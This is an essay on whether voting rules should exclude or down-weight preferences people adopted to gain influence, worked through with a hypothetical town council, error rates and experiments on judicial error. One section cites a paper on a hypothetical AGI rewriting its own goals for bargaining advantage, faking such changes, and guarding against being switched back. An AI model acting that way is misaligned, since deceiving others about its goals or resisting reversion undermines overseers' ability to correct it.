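# Excluding or Down-Weighting Preferences Suspected of Being Acquired for Influence

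## Preferences acquired for influence, and the test meant to find them

An aggregation rule, such as majority voting, turns many people's preferences into one collective decision. A weighted majority rule multiplies each person's vote by a number, the voting weight, before adding the votes up. Unequal weights violate what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls anonymity, the condition that the result should stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Designers sometimes accept this because they want certain people to count for more, and they may base the extra weight on what a person values. For instance, a conservation trust might want members who care about the land to have more say than members who joined for the car park.

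Any rule of this kind gives people a reason to hold the favoured value, and some may respond by coming to hold it. Their preference is then *strategically acquired*: they really have it now, but they adopted it because holding it would bring influence or better treatment. A *sincere* preference is one its holder would have had even if the rule didn't reward it. A designer who wants to treat the two differently needs a test to tell them apart, and any such test will make mistakes. The designer can then exclude the preferences the test flags, giving them no weight, or down-weight them, giving each a weight w between 0 and 1. The designer could also act only on strong evidence, let people appeal, or count the preference the person held before the change (reversion).

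Few authors have written about this exact choice. The closest work is moral philosophy about which preferences deserve to count at all, and a small literature on agents that rewrite their own goals.

### Why anyone filters preferences

Philosophers call the removal or correction of preferences before aggregation *laundering*. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from a problem for utilitarianism and every other view that judges outcomes by how far people get what they want. Such views give no basis for distinguishing the satisfaction of a starving person's desire for a meal from the satisfaction of a sadist's desire for a victim. The usual remedy is to give potential victims rights. Goodin thinks this gives up on preferences too early, and that one should first see whether the objectionable ones can be laundered.

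Goodin's argument rests on a distinction between output filters and input filters. An output filter rules out certain options however much support they have, and most rights work this way. An input filter excludes certain desires before support is counted. Goodin prefers input filters partly for reasons of respect. A right may stop the state from carrying out a degrading policy, but by then the state has already counted the wish to degrade someone like any other wish, which is itself an insult. He concedes that hardly any existing institution filters inputs this way. Excluding or down-weighting a suspect preference is an input filter, so there is little practical experience with it.

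Goodin looks for grounds for laundering preferences that are internal to a person's preferences, so that laundering still respects what people want. One is that choices can misrepresent the preferences behind them, as when somebody chooses on poor information. Another is reciprocal forbearance, in which each person gives up his meddlesome wishes on condition that everyone else does the same. A person may also have a desire he wishes he did not have. Or his other commitments may imply a preference he fails to acknowledge, as with a driver who won't wear a seat belt although all his plans depend on staying alive.

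The economist John Harsanyi excluded some preferences for a different reason, which Chang (2000) sets out in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. Harsanyi left "antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" out of the social utility that he wanted to maximise. On his account, people have a duty to help satisfy one another's preferences because of a general goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards one person cannot create a duty to help him hurt somebody else out of spite. The spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, but his spiteful preferences do not count towards social utility.

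Chang goes further and would exclude all *external* preferences, Ronald Dworkin's term for preferences about what other people should get. Dworkin argued that including them is double counting. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that leaving them out looks more like undercounting, because it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang grants that the charge of double counting persuades only those who have already decided, on other grounds, that the preferences should not count. Hart's objection is clearly strong when a filter discards someone's preference by mistake.

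### Origin is a different ground from content

Harsanyi and Dworkin both look at what a preference is for. The sadist's wish is objectionable however he came by it. The content of a strategically acquired preference, by contrast, may be harmless or even admirable, and the designer is happy to count the same preference when a neighbour holds it. If anything is wrong with the preference, it is only how the person acquired it.

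Harsanyi's reason therefore does not apply here. A wish to see a town's common land looked after does not set people against each other, whatever prompted it. Goodin's grounds are only slightly stronger. The preference is real, so there is no gap between choice and preference to correct. An appeal to what people want to want favours the adopter, who wanted this preference and worked to acquire it. Reciprocal forbearance is more promising. If everyone changes values to gain weight, the extra weights cancel out and everyone has gone through the change for no gain, so people might well agree in advance to refrain. But an agreement about conduct does not settle how to treat a value that somebody has already adopted.

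The best case for filtering preferences by origin probably comes from a broader remark by Goodin, quoted by Chang, that grounds for laundering can lie "in the logic of the social decision process". Suppose a council gives extra weight to people who care about the common because it takes their concern as evidence of what the town wants. If the offer of extra weight produces the concern, the council is partly measuring the effect of its own offer. But this argument depends on why the council made the offer. If it wanted more people to care about the common, the offer has worked, and there is no reason to filter out the preferences it produced.

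The two grounds also differ in the treatment they call for. Chang points out that discounting a majority's wish to persecute a minority is not enough, because a large enough majority would outweigh any discount. Such a wish has to be excluded entirely. Partial weight remains a serious option for preferences with a suspect origin, however. If very many people come to care about a common for somewhat self-interested reasons, and their numbers carry the vote, the result may be unfair to others but is not an atrocity.

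### Misreporting a preference and changing it

Social choice theorists mostly use the word "manipulation" to mean submitting a false preference, which is different from acquiring a preference for influence. The central result is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in 1973 and 1975. It covers any rule that always picks a single winner, allows at least three options to win, and accepts every possible ranking from voters. Unless such a rule makes one voter a dictator, some voter will do better in some situations by submitting a false ranking.

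The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with fifteen voters and four options, using the Borda count, which gives each voter's top choice four points, the next three, and so on down to one. Option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter's true ranking is y, x, z, w. By reporting x, y, w, z instead, that voter makes x, which they prefer to z, win by 52 to 51.

A voter who misreports his preferences still has a true ranking, which doesn't change, but his ballot departs from it. Someone who has strategically acquired a preference wants to submit an honest ballot, so he would pass a perfect lie detector test. A rule that made honesty everyone's best policy would also do nothing to discourage him, because if the rule rewards a value, he gets the reward by acquiring that value and reporting it honestly.

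### When changing one's values pays

It is not obvious that changing one's values could ever be a sensible move. Suppose an agent wants only paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It has to judge the proposal by its present standard, which is the number of paperclips, and the proposal will normally fail. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, look for exceptions. Their subject is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that can edit its own utility function, the function that specifies what it cares about. (The thesis in their title holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.) They give three conditions that are likely to cover most cases in which such an agent would want to change:

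1. The agent expects to do better after the change, as measured by its old utility function.
2. The agent cares about how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

They think the expected gain is probably both necessary and sufficient, but that it will rarely occur unless the other two conditions also hold.

Changing its goals may serve an agent's old goals better than changing only its behaviour, because others may respond to the goals themselves. In one example, two agents have to split $100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose one of them has visibly altered itself so that getting anything under $80 would cause it enormous disutility. The other agent will probably accept $20, since the alternative is nothing. The change serves the first agent's original goal, which was only to get money. If both agents make the change,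 no split satisfies both and neither gets anything.

Miller and colleagues also note that an agent would do even better by just convincing others that it had changed. It makes the real change when pretending is too likely to fail. This is awkward for a council, because getting better at exposing people who only pretend to hold the favoured value makes actually acquiring it more attractive relative to pretending.

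It is unclear how far this applies to people, because the paper relies on constructed cases rather than data, and its agents can rewrite their goals directly. People can only change their values indirectly, by choosing their company, their reading and their routines. They may foresee roughly where those choices will lead, but the process is slow and often fails. Applying the conditions to human voters assumes that at least some of them can steer their own values in this way. If none can, a designer only has to worry about voters who pretend to have preferences they don't hold.

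### Telling good value change from bad

If people do change their values to gain influence, that is not necessarily objectionable. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys ways people could manipulate a society's values when AI systems are designed to follow them. Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that alters aggregate societal values so that the resulting choice suits the actor better. His examples include killing rivals, forcibly assimilating them, and gerrymandering, but also teaching ethics, which changes what students value and which he considers good. Most of his cases involve one party acting on another's values or on how they are counted, and his example of individuals manipulating their own measured values is tactical voting. Someone who really changes their own values to gain influence also fits his definition,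 but Baum does not discuss this case.

Baum suggests three standards for telling good manipulation from bad. The first is whether the existing social choice process supports or opposes it. The second is whether it improves or worsens the specification of who counts, how to measure their values and how to combine them. The third is an ethical theory that does not rest on social choice. He insists that the standard cannot come from the aggregated values themselves, since it helps determine what those values are.

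None of the three settles the case of the adopter. A council could put the question to a vote, but the adopters would vote with the weight they had gained. The measurement is accurate in that the adopters do hold the value, and it is faulty only if the council meant to measure values that people hold independently of the reward. An outside theory might approve or object. A utilitarian, for example, could be glad that fifty more people now care about the common. Baum asks which manipulations are bad but offers no procedure for identifying the individuals whose values have a suspect origin, which a designer who has decided that origin matters still needs.

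### The counterfactual-dependence test

The obvious test to try is whether the person would still hold the preference if the rule did not reward it. Applying this test takes four steps.

1. Specify the preference and the exact reward that the rule attaches to it.
2. Describe an alternative history in which the rule never offered that reward. Everything else stays as it was, including the person's upbringing, friends and work.
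3. Estimate how likely it is that the person would hold the preference in that history. The evidence might include when the person took up the value, what he did for it where nobody was rewarding him, and how common the value is among similar people elsewhere.
4. Flag the preference if the estimated probability falls below a chosen cutoff.

The alternative history has to begin before the change. Withdrawing the reward today and seeing who drops the value would expose pretenders but miss many of the people the test is for. Someone who really has come to care about the common will judge by that concern whether to go on caring, and will probably carry on. Miller and colleagues expect the same of their artificial agents, which after a change would take precautions against being switched back.

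The answer is always an estimate, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the reward. If 200 people hold the value in the town with the reward and 150 hold it in a closely similar town without one, a reasonable guess is that about 50 hold it because of the reward. The comparison doesn't identify which 50, so the council also needs evidence about individuals, which usually has more than one plausible explanation. A resident who took up the cause a month after the council announced the reward may have wanted the weight, or may have had a child who started playing on the common that spring. Asking him is of limited use, because someone who adopted the value for the weight has good reason to deny it and may come to believe the denial after a few years.

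Another problem is that the designer objects to a motive, but the test checks whether holding the value depends on the reward. Someone might adopt the value in March for the sake of the weight, when a new neighbour would have talked them into it by June anyway. After June, they would hold the value with or without the reward, so a perfectly accurate test would clear them even though they adopted it for influence.

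Leaving such cases aside, the test can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a sincere preference that the test flags as strategic, and a *false negative* is a strategically acquired preference that it does not flag. The detection rate d is the share of strategically acquired preferences that the test flags, and the false-positive rate f is the share of sincere preferences that it flags.

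Both f and d are hard to estimate. For f, a council could run the test on people with a record of holding the value before anyone thought of the reward, since they are almost certainly sincere. But these people are also the easiest to clear, so the result will probably understate the risk to someone who came to the value later and just as sincerely. Estimating d is harder because it requires a set of known adopters, and those who confess or get caught are unlikely to resemble those who stay hidden.

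### A council with an imperfect test

Suppose a town council gives one unit of extra weight to each resident who holds a certain civic value, such as concern for the town's common land. Only the extra unit is at stake, since every resident keeps an ordinary vote. Two hundred residents hold the value, of whom 150 are sincere and 50 adopted it for the weight. The council cannot tell the two groups apart, because all 200 say, truthfully, that they care about the common.

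The council's test has d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, so it flags four in five of the adopters and one in ten of the sincere holders. That comes to 55 people, 15 of them sincere. These numbers are invented for illustration. The example also favors the council by assuming that d and f are known and fixed, when real adopters would learn what the test looks for and adjust.

Two more quantities describe each adopter's choice. Let g be what the adopter gains if the new preference counts in full, and let c be what he loses by changing his values, with both judged by his old values. Consider a resident whose main concern used to be cheap parking. Once he cares about the common, he has two units of weight in every vote, including votes on parking, and g is what the second unit is worth to his old concerns. The loss c includes the evenings he spent with the conservation volunteers until he came to share their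 enthusiasm, and the votes he will now cast to keep the common green, though his old self would have paved it. Without a test, he would gain on balance from changing whenever g is greater than c, which is Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström's condition of an expected gain, written in symbols. Both g and c will differ from one resident to the next.

It matters that he judges the change by his old values. Afterward he no longer minds voting for the common, and may be glad to, so from his new point of view much of c has disappeared. The treatment of flagged preferences can deter him only if he foresees it before the change, while he still cares mostly about parking.

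## What each kind of error costs

### How often a flag is wrong

Of the 55 residents whom the council's test flags, 15 (27 percent) are sincere. Although the test clears nine sincere holders out of ten, the share is this high because there are three times as many sincere holders as adopters.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure. If s is the share of holders who are adopters, the probability that a flagged resident is sincere is

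f(1 − s) / [f(1 − s) + ds].

With f = 0.1, d = 0.8 and s = 0.25, that is 0.075 / 0.275, or 0.27.

Statisticians call s the base rate, and it matters as much as the quality of the test. Suppose the town has the same 150 sincere holders but only 10 adopters. The test now flags 8 adopters and the same 15 sincere holders, so 65 percent of its flags are mistakes, although the test is no worse. A flag multiplies the odds that a resident is an adopter by d/f, which is 8 here. Odds of 1 to 3 become 8 to 3, but odds of 1 to 15 become only 8 to 15. With 150 sincere holders, mistakes outnumber correct flags whenever there are fewer than 19 adopters.

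The council doesn't know how many adopters there are, but it can estimate the number from the flags if it trusts its figures for d and f. Among 200 holders, it should expect 20 flags even if nobody adopted the value for influence. Each adopter raises the expected number by 0.7, so 55 flags imply 50 adopters. But the estimate is sensitive to f. If f is really 0.15, the same 55 flags imply about 38 adopters, and 44 percent of the flags are mistakes.

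The base rate also depends on how the council treats flagged preferences. If that treatment deters people from adopting the value for influence, such adopters become rarer, and sincere people make up a larger share of those the test still flags. If it deterred almost all such adopters, nearly all the remaining flags would be mistakes.

### The cost to today's decision

The immediate harm from an error is its effect on the decision at hand, holding everyone's values fixed. An error may also do harm through incentives, because people who see how the council treats others may change what they value, or what they admit to valuing.

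A false negative leaves an adopter with an extra unit of weight. The test misses ten adopters, and many of them still want cheap parking when the common isn't at stake, so they could decide a close vote on parking charges. A false positive takes a unit away from someone who has done nothing wrong, so the council gives too little weight to the people whose concern it was trying to measure.

If every misplaced unit is equally bad, the council can simply count them, as in this table for the two versions of the example.

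| | 50 adopters | 10 adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Sincere holders flagged | 15 | 15 |
| Share of flags that are mistakes | 27% | 65% |
| Adopters missed | 10 | 2 |
| Misplaced units with no test | 50 | 10 |
| Misplaced units if the council excludes flagged preferences | 25 | 17 |

With 50 adopters, exclusion halves the number of misplaced units. With 10 adopters, it increases that number, because the council takes away 15 sincere units to remove 8 strategic ones.

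The errors can partly cancel out in a particular vote. On a question about the common itself, all 200 holders are on the same side. The council wanted 150 extra units behind the common. It gets 145 with exclusion, which is closer than the 200 it would get without a test, so the outcome may be about right even though 25 residents have the wrong weight. This doesn't help the fifteen who wrongly lost their extra weight, and it doesn't help in a vote on parking, where the adopters and the sincere holders may well want different things.

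A false positive may also be worse than a false negative. Suppose wrongly flagging one sincere holder is as bad as missing k adopters. Counting only immediate harms, exclusion is then an improvement if it removes more than k adopters for every sincere holder it removes. In the main example it removes 40 adopters and 15 sincere holders, so k has to be below about 2.7.

### How missed adopters attract others

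If the council excludes flagged preferences, an adopter keeps the extra weight only if the test fails to flag him, which has probability 1 − d. Changing his values is then worthwhile if (1 − d)g is greater than c. When d = 0.8, the extra weight has to be worth more than five times what he loses by changing, but when d = 0.5 it only has to be worth more than twice that loss, so more residents will find the change worthwhile. They won't know d, but they will notice whether neighbours who took up the cause just after the announcement still have their extra weight.

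Sousa (2010) found a similar effect in an experiment on punishing people who fail to contribute to a common fund. The threat of punishment did not sustain cooperation when enforcement was unlikely.

How many people respond also depends on the size of the reward. *Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation* (Cassan, 2013) uses census records to reconstruct an unusually well measured case in colonial Punjab. In 1901 the British administration barred members of castes it listed as agricultural from transferring their farmland to anyone outside those castes. Since the listed castes owned most of the land, this shut nearly everyone else out of the market. From 1902 the government also reserved its grants of newly irrigated land for the listed castes, so people had a great deal to gain from belonging to one.

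Cassan followed 86 groups of castes from 1881 to 1921. Because the listed castes had already been growing more slowly than the others before the law, Cassan measured how the gap in growth rates changed afterwards. It moved in favour of the listed castes by about 8 percentage points per decade. A comparison with the neighbouring princely states, where the law did not apply, gave a shift of 10 to 13 points.

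Migration does not seem to explain this. The shift remained even when Cassan assumed that every immigrant after 1901 belonged to a listed caste and every emigrant to an unlisted one. The two groups also had very similar age structures, so a difference in births or deaths is an unlikely explanation. Cassan estimates that 656,177 people had switched by 1921, or 7.5 percent of the population of the unlisted castes. Between 3.9 and 8.2 percent of the land the government distributed went to switchers. The true number of switchers may be higher, because the census office had nothing to do with enforcing the land law and people had no direct reason to mislead it. Others evaded the law by having a member of a listed caste buy land for them.

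A declared caste is not a preference, however. Cassan says that the data can show manipulation of identity but not a real change in it, so the switchers may be more like residents who only pretend to care about the common. A declaration is also much quicker to change than a value, and access to farmland in Punjab was presumably worth far more than a second vote would be in a town. The 7.5 percent figure therefore can't be carried over to the council's calculations. The case does show that a legal reward can change the number of people who claim to qualify for it by enough to matter, even when the qualification seems as fixed as caste.

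### How false positives affect sincere people

A sincere holder of the value can also choose to keep quiet about it. Let v be what the extra unit is worth to him. If he is open and the council excludes flagged preferences, he gets v with probability 1 − f and nothing otherwise. He also gets nothing if he keeps quiet, so the risk of losing the extra unit gives him no reason to hide the value.

He does have a reason to keep quiet if the flag itself hurts him, for example because his neighbours then take him for a schemer. If that hurt is h, he gains from being open only when (1 − f)v is greater than fh. At f = 0.1, the hurt has to be more than nine times the value of the extra unit to keep him quiet. At f = 0.4, it has to be more than one and a half times that value. A long interview or a public hearing would also burden him, even when the test clears him.

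Other people may never come to hold the value. Someone who might have joined the conservation volunteers out of curiosity and grown to love the common may stay away if late joiners attract suspicion. Economists who write about the law recognise this kind of cost. Rasmusen (1995) counts the risk borne by people who fear a false conviction, and the useful things they refrain from doing, among the costs of convicting the innocent. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, credit the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell with the point that judicial errors discourage desirable activities, and add that it is stronger if people dislike risk.

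These costs may fall unevenly, because f is an average and some sincere people will face a much greater risk than others. *State Liability for Wrongful Conviction* (Fon and Schäfer, 2007) argues that wrongful conviction is an especially serious problem for stereotyped groups.

### When false positives encourage adoption

Penalising innocent people by mistake can also encourage the behaviour the penalty is meant to prevent. The economist I. P. L. Png showed this for the law in 1986. Someone deciding whether to break the law compares what he can expect if he breaks it with what he can expect if he obeys. If courts sometimes convict innocent people, obeying is worth less, so the penalty deters him less.

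Rizzolli and Stanca set the argument out in a simple model. Suppose a theft is worth b to the thief and the fine for theft is F. The court fines a thief with probability d and an honest person with probability f. A thief can then expect to pay dF, and an honest person can expect to pay fF. Theft doesn't pay if

(d − f)F > b.

Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose the theft is worth 10 and the fine is 20. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, stealing raises a person's expected fine by 14, which is more than the theft is worth. If f rises to 0.4, stealing raises the expected fine by only 8, which is less than the theft is worth. The effect would be the same if d instead fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

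This symmetry assumes that people care only about their average winnings. If they dislike risk, wrongful fines do more damage than wrongful acquittals. An honest person who is fined ends up poorer than he started, which makes each pound matter more to him, whereas a thief who escapes the fine ends up richer.

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, questioned the result for mistakes of identity, where a burglary took place but the police arrest the wrong person. A thief can go to prison for somebody else's burglary just as an honest person can, so the risk gives neither of them a reason to steal.

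The council never blames one resident for another's change of values, so its test doesn't make this kind of mistake. Even so, Png's result doesn't apply to the running example. A resident who still cares mainly about parking has no extra weight to lose, so the council doesn't test him. His decision depends on d, g and c, not on f. If f rose from 0.1 to 0.4, another 45 sincere holders would lose their extra unit, but adopting the value would become no more attractive to him.

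The result carries over only if people who keep their original values can also attract a flag. Suppose the council tests every resident, and anyone it flags loses something worth p, such as a vote in committee elections, along with any extra weight. Somebody who keeps his values can then expect to lose fp. An adopter gains g if the test misses him and loses p if it doesn't, and he bears the cost c either way. Adoption doesn't pay if

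(d − f)p > (1 − d)g − c.

Suppose g is 10, c is 1, p is 2 and d is 0.8, so the right-hand side is 1. When f is 0.1, the left-hand side is 1.4, and he keeps his old values. When f is 0.4, it is 0.8, and he adopts the new value. Something similar would happen if the council rewarded several values and tested everyone who held any of them. A resident who sincerely cared about the library could lose his extra weight by mistake, which would make him more tempted to switch to a better-rewarded cause.

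False positives might even discourage adoption for a while, if people mistake them for true positives. Rizzolli and Stanca credit the economist Isaac Ehrlich with observing that would-be offenders may take a convicted innocent person for a guilty one, and so overestimate their own chance of getting caught. Residents who see 55 neighbours lose their extra weight may likewise assume that all 55 were adopters, at least until they hear from the fifteen who weren't.

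### Experiments with unreliable punishment

Rizzolli and Stanca tested these predictions on 192 students in Milan. Each student decided whether to take 10 euros from another student. The fine for stealing was 10 euros, so with perfect enforcement a thief gained nothing. In the first study, 48 students made the decision repeatedly under different error rates. With no errors, 29 percent stole. When thieves had a 50 percent chance of escaping the fine, 81 percent stole. When thieves were always fined but honest students had a 50 percent chance of being fined too, 87 percent stole.

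The other 144 students made the decision only once, under one set of conditions. Of these, 75 percent stole when thieves might escape, and 92 percent stole when honest students might have to pay. The difference disappeared once the researchers varied the students' starting money, so it is not good evidence that false positives do more harm. Under either kind of error, more than 90 percent stole when they could end up with between 0 and 10 euros, and about three quarters stole when the range was 10 to 20 euros. The difference therefore came from how much money students could end up with, as ordinary risk aversion would predict. The jump from 29 percent is probably larger than one would see elsewhere, because the fine only just cancelled the gain from stealing, so any error made theft profitable.

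*Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) reports an experiment with a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. In Copenhagen, 390 economics students played in groups of five, and each received 20 points. Every point in the pot paid 0.3 points to each member, so contributing benefited the group but cost the contributor money. A computer then fined students for the points they had kept. A fine of 0.8 points for each point kept, applied without errors, made contributing more profitable than keeping points, and students contributed 17.3 points on average. A fine of 0.6 was too small to make contributing more profitable.

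The researchers then added errors, with a probability of either 25 or 50 percent. Across the two levels of fine and the two error rates, contributions fell by between 23 and 42 percent. Fining contributors by mistake did about as much damage as failing to fine free riders in three of the four treatments, and somewhat more in the fourth. In nearly every case, students also earned less with error-prone fines than in the opening round with no fines.

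In both experiments, people could be fined however they behaved, so both designs met the condition that Png's result requires. The findings are good evidence about a council that tests every resident, but they don't apply directly to one that tests only the people who hold the rewarded value.

These fines were automatic. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) found that people who handed out penalties themselves did not hold back when their evidence was poor. In the experiment, 192 people in Bonn played a similar game in groups of four for ten rounds. In most groups, players could spend money to reduce one another's earnings, and each unit spent took three from the target. The information players saw about others' contributions was accurate 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time.

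Players punished on 13 percent of occasions when the information was always accurate and on 25 percent when it was accurate only half the time, although the researchers had expected worse information to reduce punishment. Individual punishments were somewhat milder, but total punishment still rose. Contributions fell from 16.8 units out of 20 to 11.3, and earnings per round fell from 36.7 units to 31.2. Groups with equally bad information but no means of punishing earned more, about 35 units by the game's payoff formula.

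The same experiment suggests how undeserved punishment affects people. For each point of punishment, players who had contributed less than average gave about 0.7 units more in the next round, while those who had contributed at least the average gave almost 0.5 units less. A sincere conservationist whose preference loses its extra weight might likewise come to care less about the common, though people can presumably withdraw a contribution more easily than they can stop caring. The finding about careless punishment matters mainly if a council lets a panel of neighbours decide whom to flag, and less if it applies a fixed test and a fixed treatment.

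### Whether a false positive is worse

Lawyers have traditionally thought that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". Grechenig and colleagues also quote the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who put the number at five, and Benjamin Franklin, who put it at a hundred.

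Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, cite the legal scholar Richard Posner for the view that the harm of convicting an innocent person far exceeds society's gain from convicting one more guilty person. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013), in *Better that ten guilty*, give another reason to prefer mistaken acquittals to mistaken convictions. Prison is expensive, and sending an innocent person there wastes money that a mistaken acquittal would save. That argument is weaker for the council, which can exclude a preference at almost no expense.

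Rizzolli and Stanca suggest another reason, which fits the council better. Letting a thief escape leaves the rule against stealing in place, but punishing somebody who obeyed the rule contradicts it. A council that asks residents to care about the common and then penalises one who does contradicts itself in a similar way. The adopters whom the test misses also do care about the common by now, so a false negative gives too much weight to a real preference, while a false positive takes weight from a preference that has nothing wrong with it.

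None of this supports a particular number, and it isn't obvious what the number should measure. *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer*, a paper on the economics of criminal procedure, treats it as the ratio of guilty people acquitted to innocent people convicted. The council's test misses 10 adopters and flags 15 sincere holders, so its ratio is 10 to 15. If the town had 750 adopters instead of 50, the same test would miss 150 of them and still flag 15 sincere holders. That would match Blackstone's ratio of ten to one, but the sincere holders would be no safer than before. A council that aimed for a fixed ratio could therefore reach it just by attracting more adopters.

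It makes more sense to read the number as k, the relative harm of the two errors. With k at ten, exclusion would reduce immediate harm only if there were at least 188 adopters alongside the 150 sincere holders. Even with k at Cardozo's five, exclusion would not reduce that harm in the main example. But these numbers come from criminal law, and Cardozo was writing about an innocent person's death. A resident who loses one of his two units of weight suffers a much smaller wrong.

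A fixed k also treats every missed adopter as equally harmful, which ignores incentives. Suppose many residents would gain 4.5 times what they give up by changing. At d = 0.8, they can expect to gain only 0.9 times what they give up, so the change isn't worthwhile. At d = 0.75, they can expect to gain 1.125 times what they give up, so they all have a reason to adopt. A few extra misses in this range could do far more damage than the same number elsewhere.

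Laboratory experiments also show little sign of a strong general aversion to false positives. Markussen and colleagues asked 190 of their students how fair they thought other participants would find each error. About 58 percent chose "unfair" or "very unfair" for the mistaken fine, against 45 percent for the mistaken escape. When groups could pay to swap one kind of error for the other, they preferred to let free riders escape, but they offered no more than the money at stake would justify, and less than that when errors were frequent. However, losing a few points to a computer is much less serious than being thought a fraud by one's neighbours.

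The council would do better to work out k from what a flagged resident loses. If he loses one unit of weight and nobody else finds out, k may not be much above one, and exclusion leaves the town better off in the main example. If the council publishes his name as someone who changed his values for influence, k could easily be above 2.7, and the town would be better off without the test, counting only immediate losses.

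## Sincere people whose values follow an institution

The council's false-positive rate of 0.1 is an average. The false positives tend to be people whose values are recent or came from something that arrived at the same time as the reward.

### Values that come from work, company and circumstance

Economists long took people's preferences as given. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) collected evidence that preferences are endogenous, meaning that markets, firms and other institutions help to form them. Institutions can affect how people see a choice, whether they act for pay or for the sake of the activity itself, which norms survive, what tasks people do each day, and how they raise their children. Bowles admitted that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. In *The Devil is in the Details*, an essay on Bowles's later book *The Moral Economy*, Kranton (2017) thinks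 that the economics profession has "(almost) caught up" with him, since leading journals now publish much of the research.

Bowles compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent. People sometimes acquire a preference on purpose, as when someone learns to appreciate classical music after noticing how much its devotees enjoy it. More often they pick up preferences through exposure, conformity, or activities they took up for other reasons. He cites an experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks. In less than four hours, the tasks changed attitudes that nobody had mentioned, including abstract values about the individual and society. He also cites the psychologist Leon Festinger's example of a factory worker promoted to foreman. The new foreman suddenly has to give orders, which clashes with the opinions he held as a worker, and Festinger expected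 him to adopt other foremen's opinions quite quickly. Those opinions would be an unintended result of a promotion he may well have wanted.

Some people in a town also sincerely hold values they acquired from an institution. Suppose a woman joins the parks department because she needs the money, and after three years of planting and mowing she cares about the town common. She would not have come to care about it if the post office had hired her instead.

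People also choose institutions that suit the values they already have. The conservation volunteers attract residents who like being outdoors, and a town with a well-kept common attracts families who want one. Joining doesn't have to change their values, but it can make them look suspicious, because a family that moved for the common will declare the favoured value soon after arriving in a town that rewards it.

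Other people adapt to what is available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. He thought they posed a problem for any theory that judges decisions by how well they satisfy people's wants, because a lack of options may have shaped those wants. A tenant with no garden and no car might come to love the common because it is the only green place she can reach.

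Elster worried much less about character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires, than about this unconscious adjustment. The council worries more about adopters, who plan their characters, than about the tenant, who adjusts without noticing. Elster's argument therefore gives the council no reason to discount adopters, and if the council applied it consistently, it would discount the tenant instead.

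Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) warns against that step. Khader writes about development workers who meet women who seem to accept their deprivation. She argues that people with few options often bargain sensibly within them, and that outsiders should not take an adaptive preference as proof that a woman cannot choose for herself. If they suspect a preference is adaptive, she thinks they should talk to the woman and improve her options. The tenant's case is easier than most of Khader's because loving a common does the tenant no harm.

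### Where the test goes wrong

None of these people adopted the value to gain influence, and they would all pass a perfect counterfactual-dependence test. To pass, a person must still hold the value in a history where the reward is absent and everything else is unchanged. Without the reward, the woman would still work for the parks department and the tenant would still have no garden, so both would still care about the common.

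The council makes the mistake when it estimates what would have happened without the reward. Suppose it opened a community garden beside the common in the same spring as it announced the extra weight. A resident joined the garden, made friends there and grew fond of the common. Her concern began just after the announcement, and she had no earlier record of caring. In a neighbouring town with no reward, hardly anybody like her cares about the local common, but that town has no community garden either. The timing and the comparison are evidence that her concern depends on something the council did that spring, and the council mistakes this for evidence that it depends on the reward.

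Her behavior elsewhere can't show whether she acquired her values for influence. Bowles points out that a real preference, unlike mere compliance with an institution's incentives, also explains what people do outside the institution. If she picks up litter on holiday, she is evidently not pretending, but someone who set out to change his values for influence and succeeded will pick it up too.

### When a reward spreads a value that nobody sought for gain

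Even a value that does depend on the reward may not be one that its holder adopted for the reward. Bowles gives a simple model of how values spread. Suppose each adult in a town either cares about the common or does not, and let p be the share who do. As people grow up they copy the values of others. They are more likely to copy a value if its holders do well, and more likely to copy one that is already common. The share stops changing when

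ασ(p − k) / (1 − α) = b_y − b_x.

The left side is the pull of conformity, where σ is its strength and k is the share of holders at which it favours neither side. The right side is the difference between how well people do without the value (b_y) and with it (b_x). The number α, between 0 and 1, is how much conformity matters relative to doing well.

In a town of 1,000 adults with α = 0.5, σ = 1 and k = 0.1, the left-hand side is p − 0.1. Suppose that without a reward the right-hand side is 3p − 0.4, perhaps because there is less for each person to do when more people look after the common. The two sides are equal when p is 0.15, so 150 residents care. A reward worth 0.1 to each holder lowers the right-hand side to 3p − 0.5, which raises p to 0.2, so 200 residents care.

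A comparison between this town and one without the reward would correctly suggest that 50 people hold the value because of the reward, which matches the number of adopters in the main example. But the model does not require any of them to have wanted extra weight. Children may just have copied adults who seemed to be doing well. Bowles reports a finding by Robert LeVine that may have a similar explanation. Cultural groups in Nigeria differed in how much their members valued achievement. Religion and education did not explain these differences, which were consistent with long-standing differences in opportunities for competitive advancement.

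The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. Kranton notes that policies can erode people's social motives. If the extra weight led 20 residents who had cared about the common for its own sake to stop caring, and 70 others adopted the value to get the extra weight, the total would rise by only 50.

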